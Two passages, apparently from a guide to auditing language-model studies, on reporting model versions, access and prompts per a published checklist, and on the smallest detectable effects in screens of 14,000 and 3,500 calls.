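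A product name is not enough to identify the model. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues point out in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* that "ChatGPT" can refer to many versions, and that the same version may behave differently in a web interface because of hidden instructions. Their 14-item checklist, based on votes by an expert panel, includes the exact version, date and method of access, settings, number of runs and full prompts. It omits the reference distribution and the smallest detectable effect, so an auditor has to add these. The network's guidance also recommends naming the company that hosts the model, because hosts may run the same model with different capabilities.

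The smallest detectable effect tells readers how to interpret a result of "no interaction found". Here it means the effect that one uncorrected 5% test would detect 80% of the time:

| Screen | Average effect of an additive component | Interaction of one pair |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 calls | 4.4 points | 15.5 points |
| 3,500 calls | 8.9 points | 31 points |

The smaller audit does not show that the components are additive, since it could easily have missed an interaction of 20 points. These limits apply only to effects that appear in a fair share of backgrounds. Even without noise, 20 trajectories have a 28% chance of missing an effect that requires four other components to be present.
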